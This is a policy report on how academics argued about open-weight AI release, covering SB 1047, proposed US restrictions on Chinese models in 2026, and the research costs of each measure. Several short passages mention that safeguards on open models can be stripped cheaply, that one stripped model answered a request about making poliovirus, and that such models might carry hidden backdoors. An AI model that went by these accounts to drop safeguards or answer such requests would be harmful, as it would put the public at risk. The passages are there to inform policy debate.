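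Marcus and Bengio appear to have been right that the text of the bill did not put a student's downloaded copy at risk of deletion. But the bill could still have affected students indirectly, if companies such as Meta had stopped publishing models for fear of the legal consequences. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that even after the changes, compliance would be a significant burden for companies that release their work openly. Bengio accepted that compliance would be more than a formality for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Neither Li nor Bengio offered evidence of what Meta or any other company would have done.

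### Letters for and against the bill

Researchers at seven University of California campuses, along with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement against SB 1047. CalChamber (2024), a business group that also opposed the bill, quotes the statement at length. The signatories called their perspective "researcher-centric" and warned that the bill would harm research by discouraging open releases. They also called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and doubted that anyone could yet forecast AI risks or assess capabilities scientifically. Unlike Li, they explicitly argued both that they needed the models and that the claims of danger were weak.

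In September an *Open Letter* asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill because it would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. Most of the 228 signatories were founders, investors or company staff, and only about 20 listed a university. The letter doesn't mention researchers' access to models, but some of the academics added comments. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that open-source models were essential for AI research, including safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate particular uses and not "make people scared" to release models. William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, feared the bill would divert money from core teaching and research.

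University titles can hide commercial ties. LeCun signed the veto letter only as a New York University professor, although he still worked for Meta. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia signed it only as Berkeley professors, but both had co-founded Databricks, a software company that had told NTIA developers should be free to publish even the most advanced models. Robin Rombach had signed LAION's April 2023 letter as a doctoral student who had helped develop Stable Diffusion. By September 2024 he was chief executive of Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and he signed the veto letter in that role.

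The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, also supported a veto. Its university members include Cornell and Berkeley, but their membership does not mean their professors agreed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, was one of the bill's best-known supporters.

On 7 August 2024, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They pointed out that it required no licence or government permission to train or deploy a model. They considered the risk of catastrophic misuse, or of AI systems acting without human direction, "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and thought some of the dangers could arrive within years. They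 compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies and governments had worked deliberately to make safe.

The four professors never mentioned open weights or researchers' access to models. Lessig founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work freely, so it would be hard to dismiss all four as hostile to openness. Bengio addressed the subject in the Fortune article a week later, describing lifelong support for open source but not for openness as "an end in itself". He cited as an example an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, in breach of the developer's terms, and that nobody could withdraw. He thought the acceptable level of risk should be decided democratically rather than left to the most reckless company.

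The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters. Comparing that figure with the number of academic opponents doesn't show what most academics thought, because both sides recruited their own signatories and nobody surveyed the academics who didn't sign.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The veto also ended its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given researchers and start-ups low-cost access to compute, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the senator's office. Li had opposed the bill but had also called for more public investment in AI, some of which the bill would have provided. Wiener later introduced SB 53, which became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. In a statement that Wiener's office published, Clark Barrett, who co-directs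 the Stanford Center for AI Safety, described SB 53 as a step towards balancing "progress and prudence".

### Chinese models in 2026

SB 1047 concerned what a developer had to do before publishing a model, whereas the 2026 proposals would limit the use of models that Chinese companies had already published. Just Security lists proposals including a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from regulators. Some of the arguments depended on where the models came from. Senator Cotton's office published a letter warning that Chinese open-weight models could contain hidden backdoors and that audits offered only limited reassurance.

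On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted an open letter on X in response to talk of a ban. Fortune reports that Meta, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity were among the early signatories, and that Microsoft then published a longer list including OpenAI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) eventually listed about 270 companies and other organisations, none of which was a university.

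The signatories of the industry letter argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They do not mention China. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. They expect universities to be among the beneficiaries, and ask the government to provide more compute for researchers and start-ups. Companies made this case partly on researchers' behalf, so the letter is not evidence of what academics think. The absence of universities among the signatories does not show that academics disagreed either, because the signatories were organisations and a professor could not have signed alone.

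Four days later, Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, complained in the essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides, including among academics, had made the debate shallow (Artzi, 2026). Academics were "cheering on the open side", Artzi wrote, because open models were "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)". Li and the California researchers had cited academic needs as a reason for lawmakers to protect open models, whereas Artzi used them to explain academics' opinions.

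Artzi was equally sceptical of companies. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia benefits if many developers train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Artzi disclosed a job at Google DeepMind, claimed to write solely as a Cornell professor, and avoided discussing Google, which is on Microsoft's final list of signatories.

Artzi's essay doesn't recommend or oppose a ban. Artzi thought openness could spread power more widely, protect privacy, encourage new ideas and keep academic research healthy. But Artzi took the safety arguments seriously. Safeguards on closed models are imperfect, but they still make misuse harder. Regulators may also find it easier to oversee a few large companies, which can be held liable when something goes wrong.

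According to Artzi, both camps had neglected who pays for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software, but training a model requires expensive chips and electricity. If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation, the closed companies are partly paying for the open models. The Chinese government may be paying for the rest through industrial policy. Artzi admitted that outsiders could only speculate about the size of any state support. If there is such support, academics' supply of models depends on decisions in Beijing as well as on American release policy.

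Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the US government had not imposed a general ban on these models or put their Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The government had relied on narrower measures, such as limits on its own purchasing.

### Four positions on release

Many academics believe that developers should be free to publish their models unless there is a strong reason to stop them. LAION's supporters and Ganguli want the law to target harmful uses, since a hospital and a criminal can use the same model. They also believe that science normally works in the open and that wide scrutiny makes technology safer. The Stanford and Princeton group also favors openness by default, but says that good evidence that open models add to a particular danger could justify restrictions.

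Others would make release depend on a model's test results. The working group favours this approach, with a bias towards openness. Russell, Hinton, Lessig and Bengio also wanted testing, and compared it with the checks society already expects for medicines. They supported SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for showing that they had taken reasonable care, but would not have forbidden open release.

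A stricter view is that developers should keep the weights of their most capable models private. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued for this in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which the working group cites. They accepted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, but argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as controlled access for researchers. Neither the four professors' letter nor Bengio's article proposes this, and opponents of SB 1047 who said it would end open-source AI were attributing to its supporters a position they had not taken.

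Some academics put more weight on public computing, which would make universities less dependent on what companies decide to publish. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) recommends continued government investment and doesn't discuss release rules. To show the need, it compares two orders for Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week, 300 for Princeton and 350,000 for Meta. Three of its six authors, Kevin Klyman, Caroline Meinhardt and Daniel Zhang, had also signed the Stanford and Princeton comment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made a related proposal in 2026, calling for nationally governed AI. Public computing is compatible with any of the other views. LAION wanted it alongside light regulation, and SB 1047 combined it with mandatory testing.

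### Research access and the size of the risk

The statements that support or oppose restrictions rely on two different claims, which the table separates.

| Statement | Does it argue from research access? | What does it say about the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, April 2023 | Yes, citing academic freedom | Varies by model; the highest-risk systems need secure testing |
| LAION, September 2023 | Yes, citing reproducibility | Openness makes AI more secure |
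| Stanford HAI, March 2024 | Yes, for safety research and reproducibility | Unproven in most areas, considerable for sexual images |
| AI Policy and Governance Working Group, March 2024 | In part, as one public benefit among several | Could grow, and developers cannot undo a release |
| Li, August 2024 | Yes, for students and universities | No estimate; the bill overlooks bias and deepfakes |
| California researchers, quoted by CalChamber, August 2024 | Yes | Hypothetical, and not yet open to scientific forecasting |
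| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, August 2024 | No | Probable and significant enough to require testing |
| *Open Letter*, September 2024 | Only in some signatories' comments | The bill is not grounded in evidence |
| Artzi, July 2026 | Yes, including for Artzi's own work | The security and safety concerns are valid |

Seven of the nine base their arguments at least partly on research access. Only the Stanford and Princeton group and the California researchers directly argue that the evidence for serious danger is weak, and the first group makes exceptions. The selection is small and favours well-known campaigns, so the proportions might differ among the hundreds of other comments NTIA received.

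A legislator could accept either claim and reject the other, because a model's usefulness to researchers doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Open weights might be essential to a thousand doctoral projects and still help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. To decide whether to restrict a model, the legislator needs an estimate of the danger and an account of what research would lose. Li's article covers only the loss to research, while the four professors' letter describes the danger without considering whether researchers would lose access to models.

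The two claims overlap in an argument made by both Gonzalez and the Stanford and Princeton group, that open weights make AI safer by letting more people study it. If they are right, restricting release could increase some of the risks it was meant to reduce. But the argument depends on how much safety research needs newly released models rather than older ones or structured access. Neither Gonzalez's comment nor the Stanford and Princeton submission measures that.

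## What would proposed restrictions cost academics?

Few of the academics who argued about open release said which research a particular rule would stop. In its 2024 review of policy options, NTIA warned that limits on publishing weights could slow research, including safety research, but said the effect would depend on the type and severity of the limits. The effect on academics depends mainly on which models a rule covers and whether it binds the companies that publish models or the people who use them.

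| Restriction | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on academic work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Under discussion in Washington, with no general US requirement for open-weight models | New models arrive later, and some may never arrive |
| Thresholds on training compute | In force in the EU and California; New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Very little directly, since none of these laws forbids publication |
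| Bans by country of origin | No general US ban; narrower bans cover some government systems | Researchers lose Qwen, the open-weight family that most recent papers use |
| Limits on federal contractors | In force for DeepSeek on Pentagon contracts; two House committee chairs want a wider ban | Projects under contract have to change models |
| Export controls | The US lifted its June order on two closed models; China is reportedly considering controls of its own | Foreign students lose access, or fewer new Chinese models appear |
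| Limits on distillation | US officials have threatened sanctions | Depends on whether the limits reach small research projects |

### Tests before release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in a statement the company published on 27 July 2026. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaved as its developer intended. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes two ways to organise such testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would instead have a government centre run a network of approved auditors.

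The mildest effect on a doctoral student would be a delay. If testing before release took three months, a student fine-tuning last year's Qwen would hardly notice, but one comparing the newest models would have to publish later or leave out those still in testing. A failed test would be worse for the student, because the developer would have to fix the model or keep its weights private and sell access instead.

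Open-weight models would probably fail safety checks more often than closed ones, because developers cannot monitor or block people who have downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want closer checks to start at lower levels of dangerous ability for developers of open-weight models. A model with a given level of hacking skill might then be acceptable to offer through an API but not as a download. Customers who only want answers could still use the model, but interpretability researchers would not get the weights they need.

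Removable safeguards add to this difference. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's AI risk review should cover open models. It discusses the common objection that testing a model with its safeguards in place is pointless because users can remove them within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. Testers could meet the objection by removing the safeguards themselves, but more models would then fail.

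*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the standards the paper proposes, and most met none of them. Making these standards compulsory would have affected nearly every recent release. It might not have stopped them, since developers who hadn't run the tests could still pass them. But testing costs money, and a university or small non-profit can afford it less easily than Alibaba can. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier so that it doesn't burden everyone else.

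A testing rule could also become a ban on Chinese models if their developers refused to take part. Just Security says they might refuse, though it notes that China already screens models before public release. Refusal is less of an obstacle with open weights, because testers can download a published model without the developer's help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

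### Thresholds on training compute

A compute threshold is simpler to apply than a test because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers of models above these thresholds must, for example, publish a safety framework or report serious incidents, but they may still publish the weights.

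Four A100s would need about 6,400 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a student's own training runs are in no danger of crossing the line. Many of the models that students download fall below it too. Alibaba reported that it trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, on which the *s1* team built, the usual formula gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

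This is about a third of the European threshold. The *s1* team's own fine-tuning added only a few millionths of that amount.

Compute is a rough guide to danger, however. Better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, and training a small model on a large one's answers can make it much more capable. If regulators lowered their thresholds in response, the rules would cover models that academics use every day. Companies might also stop publishing large models to avoid the duties, though the AI Act's partial exemption for open models gives them a reason to stay below the threshold.

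### Few academics can run the largest models

A limit on only the most capable open-weight models would mostly affect very large ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Software can compress each weight from the usual two bytes to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. In compressed form, K3 needs

(2.8 × 10¹²) × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A data-centre GPU such as the A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 of them. The model needs further memory for the text it is processing. At $19,000 each, 18 A100s would cost $342,000. The typical academic has four GPUs, often with less than 80 gigabytes each.

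Fine-tuning requires much more memory. To adjust every weight with standard methods, a computer also has to store gradients and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. The table gives the minimum number of 80-gigabyte GPUs for each task.

| Parameters | Running the model at 4 bits | Running it at 16 bits | Fine-tuning every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
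| 70 billion | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2.8 trillion | 18 | 70 | 560 |

Less demanding methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, considerably reduce the figures in the last column. But they still require the full model in memory, so a group with four GPUs still couldn't use them on K3. A rule against publishing models of this size would therefore stop few academics from doing work they can now do on their own machines.

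Some academics would lose access to open models that they use through cloud companies. The CUNY AI Lab buys access to large open-weight models this way, at a fraction of the price of the leading closed ones. If the developers had kept the weights private, other companies could not have hosted the models, and CUNY would have had less choice and probably higher bills. Researchers who study many models side by side would also have fewer to compare.

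The same hardware barrier affects the case for a limit. Tse and colleagues reason that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models, since running and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise. However, criminals can rent GPUs as easily as universities can. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that the compute needed to strip the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars.

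### What small models owe to large ones

A student who never runs a large model may still benefit from one, because developers often distil small models from the outputs of large ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The company also fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters and could run on a laptop.

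Whether a limit on large weights would end the supply of small distilled models depends on what it forbids. If a company may train a large model but not publish it, it can still distil a small one and publish that. Google does this with Gemma, an open-weight family that it has trained partly on the outputs of larger models. But outsiders could no longer distil the large model for purposes that don't interest the company, such as building a medical assistant in a language with few speakers, unless the company offered an API whose terms allowed it.

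The supply of small models would suffer more if a limit discouraged companies from training large models at all, or if companies decided that publishing even small models was no longer worth the legal trouble. Nobody has shown how likely either outcome is, and this is the main uncertainty in estimating how much a limit that applies only at the frontier would harm academics.

Academics also use frontier weights through shared services that host large models for remote experiments. A limit on K3 would remove it from such a service, and individual users could not run it on their own. This matters most to safety researchers, whose findings about small models may not hold for the most capable ones.

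### A ban on Chinese models

A ban by country of origin would have a very different effect, because it would cover Chinese models of every size. Qwen appeared in 22 per cent of 2026 papers that used a single model family and 62 per cent of those that used several. A student would lose access to Kimi K3 and also to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits on a desktop graphics card and poses little of the danger that worries officials about the larger model.

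The 22 per cent figure overstates what American academics would lose, because Chinese researchers wrote many of those papers and a US ban would not bind them. Among single-family papers with no apparent link to China, about 9 per cent used a Chinese open-weight model. Researchers who compare several families could usually leave Qwen out, though their conclusions would cover fewer of the models in use.

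Researchers in other countries could lose access as well. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen and mentions Indian academic research among the work that Chinese open models support. A US ban would not apply to a laboratory in Delhi, but if it also barred American platforms such as Hugging Face from hosting the models, the laboratory would have to download them elsewhere.

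The cost would depend largely on whether a ban covered copies that researchers already had. If it applied only to new releases, a student could finish a thesis using the existing version. If it covered all use, anyone in the United States who wanted to check the *s1* results would need permission to run the model, because *s1* is a modified Qwen model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that modified and renamed models are hard to trace, so a university might struggle to tell which models on its machines were covered.

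SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which would have effectively stopped US companies from using their models without a licence. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put both sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table".

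An Entity List designation alone would probably not stop academics from using a model. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is already on the list, yet in July 2026 Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, and the CUNY AI Lab included the model in its price comparison. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, and downloading a published model supplies the company with nothing. Just Security calls using export controls against imports "puzzling". It also describes an emergency order against transactions with Chinese developers, which could apply more broadly.

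Zhou reported that none of this had become a general ban by mid-October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a gentler approach that Congress was also considering, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such a law would let academics keep using Qwen and might give them another option.

How much a ban would hurt depends on what could replace Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that American developers have no open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on both cost and quality. But its investigation concerned companies such as Airbnb, which need a cheap and capable model for a product. A student testing a new fine-tuning method can often use Gemma, Llama or OLMo instead, since the method matters more than the score. The student would mainly lose the time needed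 to repeat earlier runs and the ability to compare results directly with papers that used Qwen. Researchers who work on Chinese text or need the highest score a small model can reach would have more trouble.

### Work under federal contracts

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text of a ban that Congress has already passed. Contractors may not use DeepSeek's models to perform Department of Defense contracts. The ban covers other Chinese developers' models only if the secretary of defense decides that they pose a national security risk and issues guidance to exclude them.

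Suppose a university has a Pentagon contract to build software that summarises engineering reports. Its researchers could not use DeepSeek's R1 to grade the summaries, but a student in the same laboratory could use it for an unrelated thesis, because the ban covers only work on the contract. The text refers to contracts and not to grants, which fund much of universities' basic research. A cautious university might still remove DeepSeek from all its shared machines to avoid having to separate contract work from other work.

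The secretary may grant a waiver for "scientifically valid research" or for testing that national security requires. This is one of the few provisions in any of these measures that protects researchers as users. But the secretary decides case by case and must find the waiver necessary, so a student could hardly plan a thesis that depends on one.

Qwen could be excluded next. In June 2026 the Pentagon added its developer, Alibaba, to a list of companies that it says aid the Chinese military (Fortune, 2026). According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), such a listing once mainly damaged a company's reputation, but later laws have attached procurement restrictions to it. The listing changes little for the AI ban, because Section 1532 already lets the secretary exclude models from any developer based in China, but it may make the secretary more likely to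 exclude Qwen.

The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of 20 November 2026 proposes broader restrictions. One of its 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), is to bar models developed in China from all federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not yet binding. If Congress adopted them, the ban would extend to civilian agencies and cover Qwen as well as DeepSeek. Universities that run national laboratories for the Department of Energy do so under contract, so laboratory staff could lose access to models that colleagues on the main campus could still use.

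The committee also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. For a research group with a federal contract, this would mean recording which model each of its own models came from. This would add paperwork, but it would also help other scientists, because papers often don't name the exact model they used.

October's DeepSeek ban is narrower. It applies to civilian agencies' own IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP, so it affects scientists at federal research institutes but not those who use university computers.

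### Export controls on either side

Khawam explains that the US government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated foreigners' access to a model on Anthropic's computers as an export that needed a licence, even when those foreigners were in the United States. If the government applied the same rule to a model on a university's machines, foreign students would have to stop experiments that their American colleagues could continue. Research groups with many foreign members would suffer most.

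Such a rule is hard to combine with open release. Anyone can download published weights, so a company that needed a licence for every foreign recipient could not publish them. Once the weights are public, restricting a foreign student's access to them achieves little. American export rules normally exclude published material, partly for this reason. To control an open-weight model through export law, a government would therefore have to act before publication or against the companies that host the model.

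Academics could also lose access to Chinese models if Beijing restricts them. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, and the House report repeated in November that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced ones. Uren thinks China's leaders will grow uneasy as companies release models that are increasingly capable of hacking and whose safeguards are easy to remove. If Beijing limited only the most advanced models, academics would still have the small Qwen models they use most, at least until those became outdated.

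The House report found that some Chinese developers have also changed their licences to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Universities are unlikely to count as large commercial users, but free access can end gradually through such changes, without action by either government.

American policy can also reduce the supply of open models without restricting their release. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models but wants stricter controls on the chips used to train them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that neither a ban nor inaction would serve American interests and that the United States should act directly to weaken China's AI developers. If these policies work, academics will keep the right to download Chinese models, but future ones will be fewer or less capable.

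### Limits on distillation

American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling US models on a huge scale without permission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this. Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models.

Academics also distil models. For example, *s1* fine-tuned a model on reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. A law against training on a closed model's outputs without permission could have covered this project, one of the best-known examples of cheap academic research. Amodei's proposal is aimed at "industrial-scale" operations, so it would presumably spare a project like this. But legislators would have to define the term, perhaps by the number of outputs, the use of false accounts or the intention to compete with the original developer.

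Even without a law, companies can write limits into their terms of service, hide a model's chain of reasoning or block accounts that ask for too many outputs. A student who collects tens of thousands of answers for a dataset may look like a company stealing capabilities, even if the student's purpose is harmless. Access programmes for named researchers could solve this, provided the company approved of the project.

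The indirect effect on academics depends on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. Amodei believes that it helps them stay within a few months of the American frontier. If so, a successful crackdown would also leave academics with less capable free models to download. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers its role overstated. If they are right, academics would lose little from a ban that exempts small research projects.

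### Why exemptions for universities protect so little

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research as large developers. This exemption has some legal purpose, because the amended law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and many research universities take in more than that. In practice it changes little, because no university trains models anywhere near the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

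In his July statement, Amodei praised recent industry proposals that would test the most capable models and entirely exempt less capable ones, "such as those from startups and academia". The exemption appears to depend on a model's capabilities, with academia only an example of where less capable models come from. It would therefore also cover less capable models published by non-profit research institutes that are not universities, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. A university that built a very capable model would not be exempt from testing it.

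Both exemptions apply to academics as developers, but most academics are mainly users of models from companies that the exemptions don't cover. The *s1* team would have been free to publish its fine-tuned model under either rule. But if a rule had stopped Alibaba from publishing Qwen2.5, the exemption would not have helped the team. An exemption from testing also wouldn't help academics if models were banned by country of origin.

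Li had a similar worry about SB 1047. The bill's cost thresholds excluded academic developers, but universities could still have lost access to models they relied on, even with a promise not to regulate universities.

A rule could protect academic access by letting approved researchers obtain weights that the public may not. Meta tried this kind of selective release in February 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights online. A government that considered a model too dangerous to publish would probably not send copies to hundreds of universities, and would want researchers to use the model on secure machines instead.

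### Public computers and shared services

If academics could train their own models, they would need companies' weights less. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with other federal agencies and companies contributing computing time, data and software. The pilot has since supported several hundred research projects. An allocation can let a student whose university has few GPUs run an experiment they would otherwise have to drop.

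Public computing cannot replace the supply of pre-trained models. Training one 8-billion-parameter model in 90 days takes about 750 A100s, so even a public system with 7,500 of them could train only ten at a time, with no capacity left for other work. Most users would still download a model and spend their allocation on fine-tuning it. More public computing could increase academics' interest in large open-weight models, because a group with access to 24 GPUs could run Kimi K3.

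California's CalCompute has not yet given researchers any GPUs. It was first proposed in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and returned in SB 53, but that law provides only for a group to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, subject to funding.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service for experiments on models' internals, is closer to a substitute for owning large machines. Northeastern University leads it with NSF funding. But NDIF needs a model's weights to host it. If publishing large models were banned, NDIF could offer only older large models unless a company agreed to lend it a closed one. The company would then want strict security and some control over who used the model.

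### Access on a company's terms

Companies already run programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI, for example, has offered academics up to $1,000 in credits for its API. At the prices CUNY recorded for GPT-5.5, this would buy about 33 million output tokens, enough for a substantial study of how the model answers questions. Credits don't help researchers who need to read a model's activations, keep using a fixed version of it or process confidential records on site.

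More generous structured access could meet some of these needs, as the range of uses in interpretability shows. But the company would still choose the projects, and a government could interrupt access. When Mythos 5 returned after the June suspension, American companies and federal agencies regained access first. An academic who plans to publish unflattering results about a company's model may also hesitate to rely on that company's permission.

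### Publicly funded open models

The main versions of OLMo, the fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, which suits academic hardware. Apertus, which Swiss universities built on a public supercomputer, comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion. Both families are better than Qwen for research into how training shapes a model's behaviour, because Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data private. They would also be unaffected by most of the proposed American restrictions. Just Security names the Allen Institute among the developers whose models the US government would probably still approve if it acted against Chinese ones.

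Few papers so far use alternatives such as OLMo. Some researchers may need higher scores or support for more languages, while others choose Qwen because earlier papers did. A ban on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to follow those papers, and OLMo could then gain users quickly, as Qwen did when academics moved away from Llama.

Public models would need steady funding to keep up. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for a project led by the Allen Institute to build open models for science. That is a large sum for academic research, but leading companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. The House report's recommendation to "build the American alternative" could bring more money, but the report focuses on what businesses will buy, and a model that suits Airbnb might not come with the training data scientists want.

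OLMo also relies partly on companies. The Allen Institute has used text generated by other developers' models, including closed ones, in the later stages of training. A strict limit on distillation could therefore make this public alternative harder to build while other restrictions increased academics' need for it.

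## How strong are academics' arguments on the risks of open release?

Whether a restriction is justified depends on how dangerous the models are, not only on how much it hinders academics. The Stanford and Princeton group based its claim that the evidence of danger was thin on a method of assessing risk, which anyone can examine without knowing what the group stood to gain.

### Six steps for estimating the added risk

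*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the method for assessing marginal risk a month before several of its 25 authors signed the comment to NTIA. Most of the 25 worked at universities or non-profits, and a few at companies such as Meta and GitHub. By the paper's reasoning, a model that explains a piece of biology adds little marginal risk if Wikipedia explains it too.

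The table shows the six steps and how they applied them to one danger, the use of AI to search software for security flaws.

| Step | What the assessor does | Answer for automated searches for flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Name the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources | Individuals, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | Establish how serious the danger is without open models | Attackers already have free tools that find flaws, and they need only one |
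| Existing defences | List what protects people now | Defenders run the same tools first, use several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Look for signs that open models make things worse | No known case of successful malicious use. Providers of closed models would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| Ease of defence | Ask how defenders could adapt | Models help defenders test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
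| Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not dramatically favour attackers |

These answers led to the low rating that the group later reported to NTIA. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from non-consensual sexual images as considerable because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already documented victims.

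Kapoor and colleagues judged six earlier studies incomplete. One of them had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but that information was also available online. Two other studies found that language models did not significantly improve access to it compared with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but it could not establish by itself that open models had increased the danger.

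This was a fair reading of the evidence in early 2024, and requiring a specific attacker and a specific comparison improved on general warnings. But the paper supports a narrower conclusion than some opponents of regulation drew from it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework covers only known dangers and provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. A legislator could accept everything in the paper and still not know whether a particular model was safe to publish.

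### What a small gap between open and closed models means

An open model's marginal risk depends partly on how far it trails the closed models that people can already use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that had first matched its score. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The real gap is larger if companies reached those scores sooner with models they kept private, as they may have.

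The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of AISI's tests was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. No one was actively defending the simulated network, so the result does not show how either model would perform against a well-protected target.

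The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because public test questions end up in training data.

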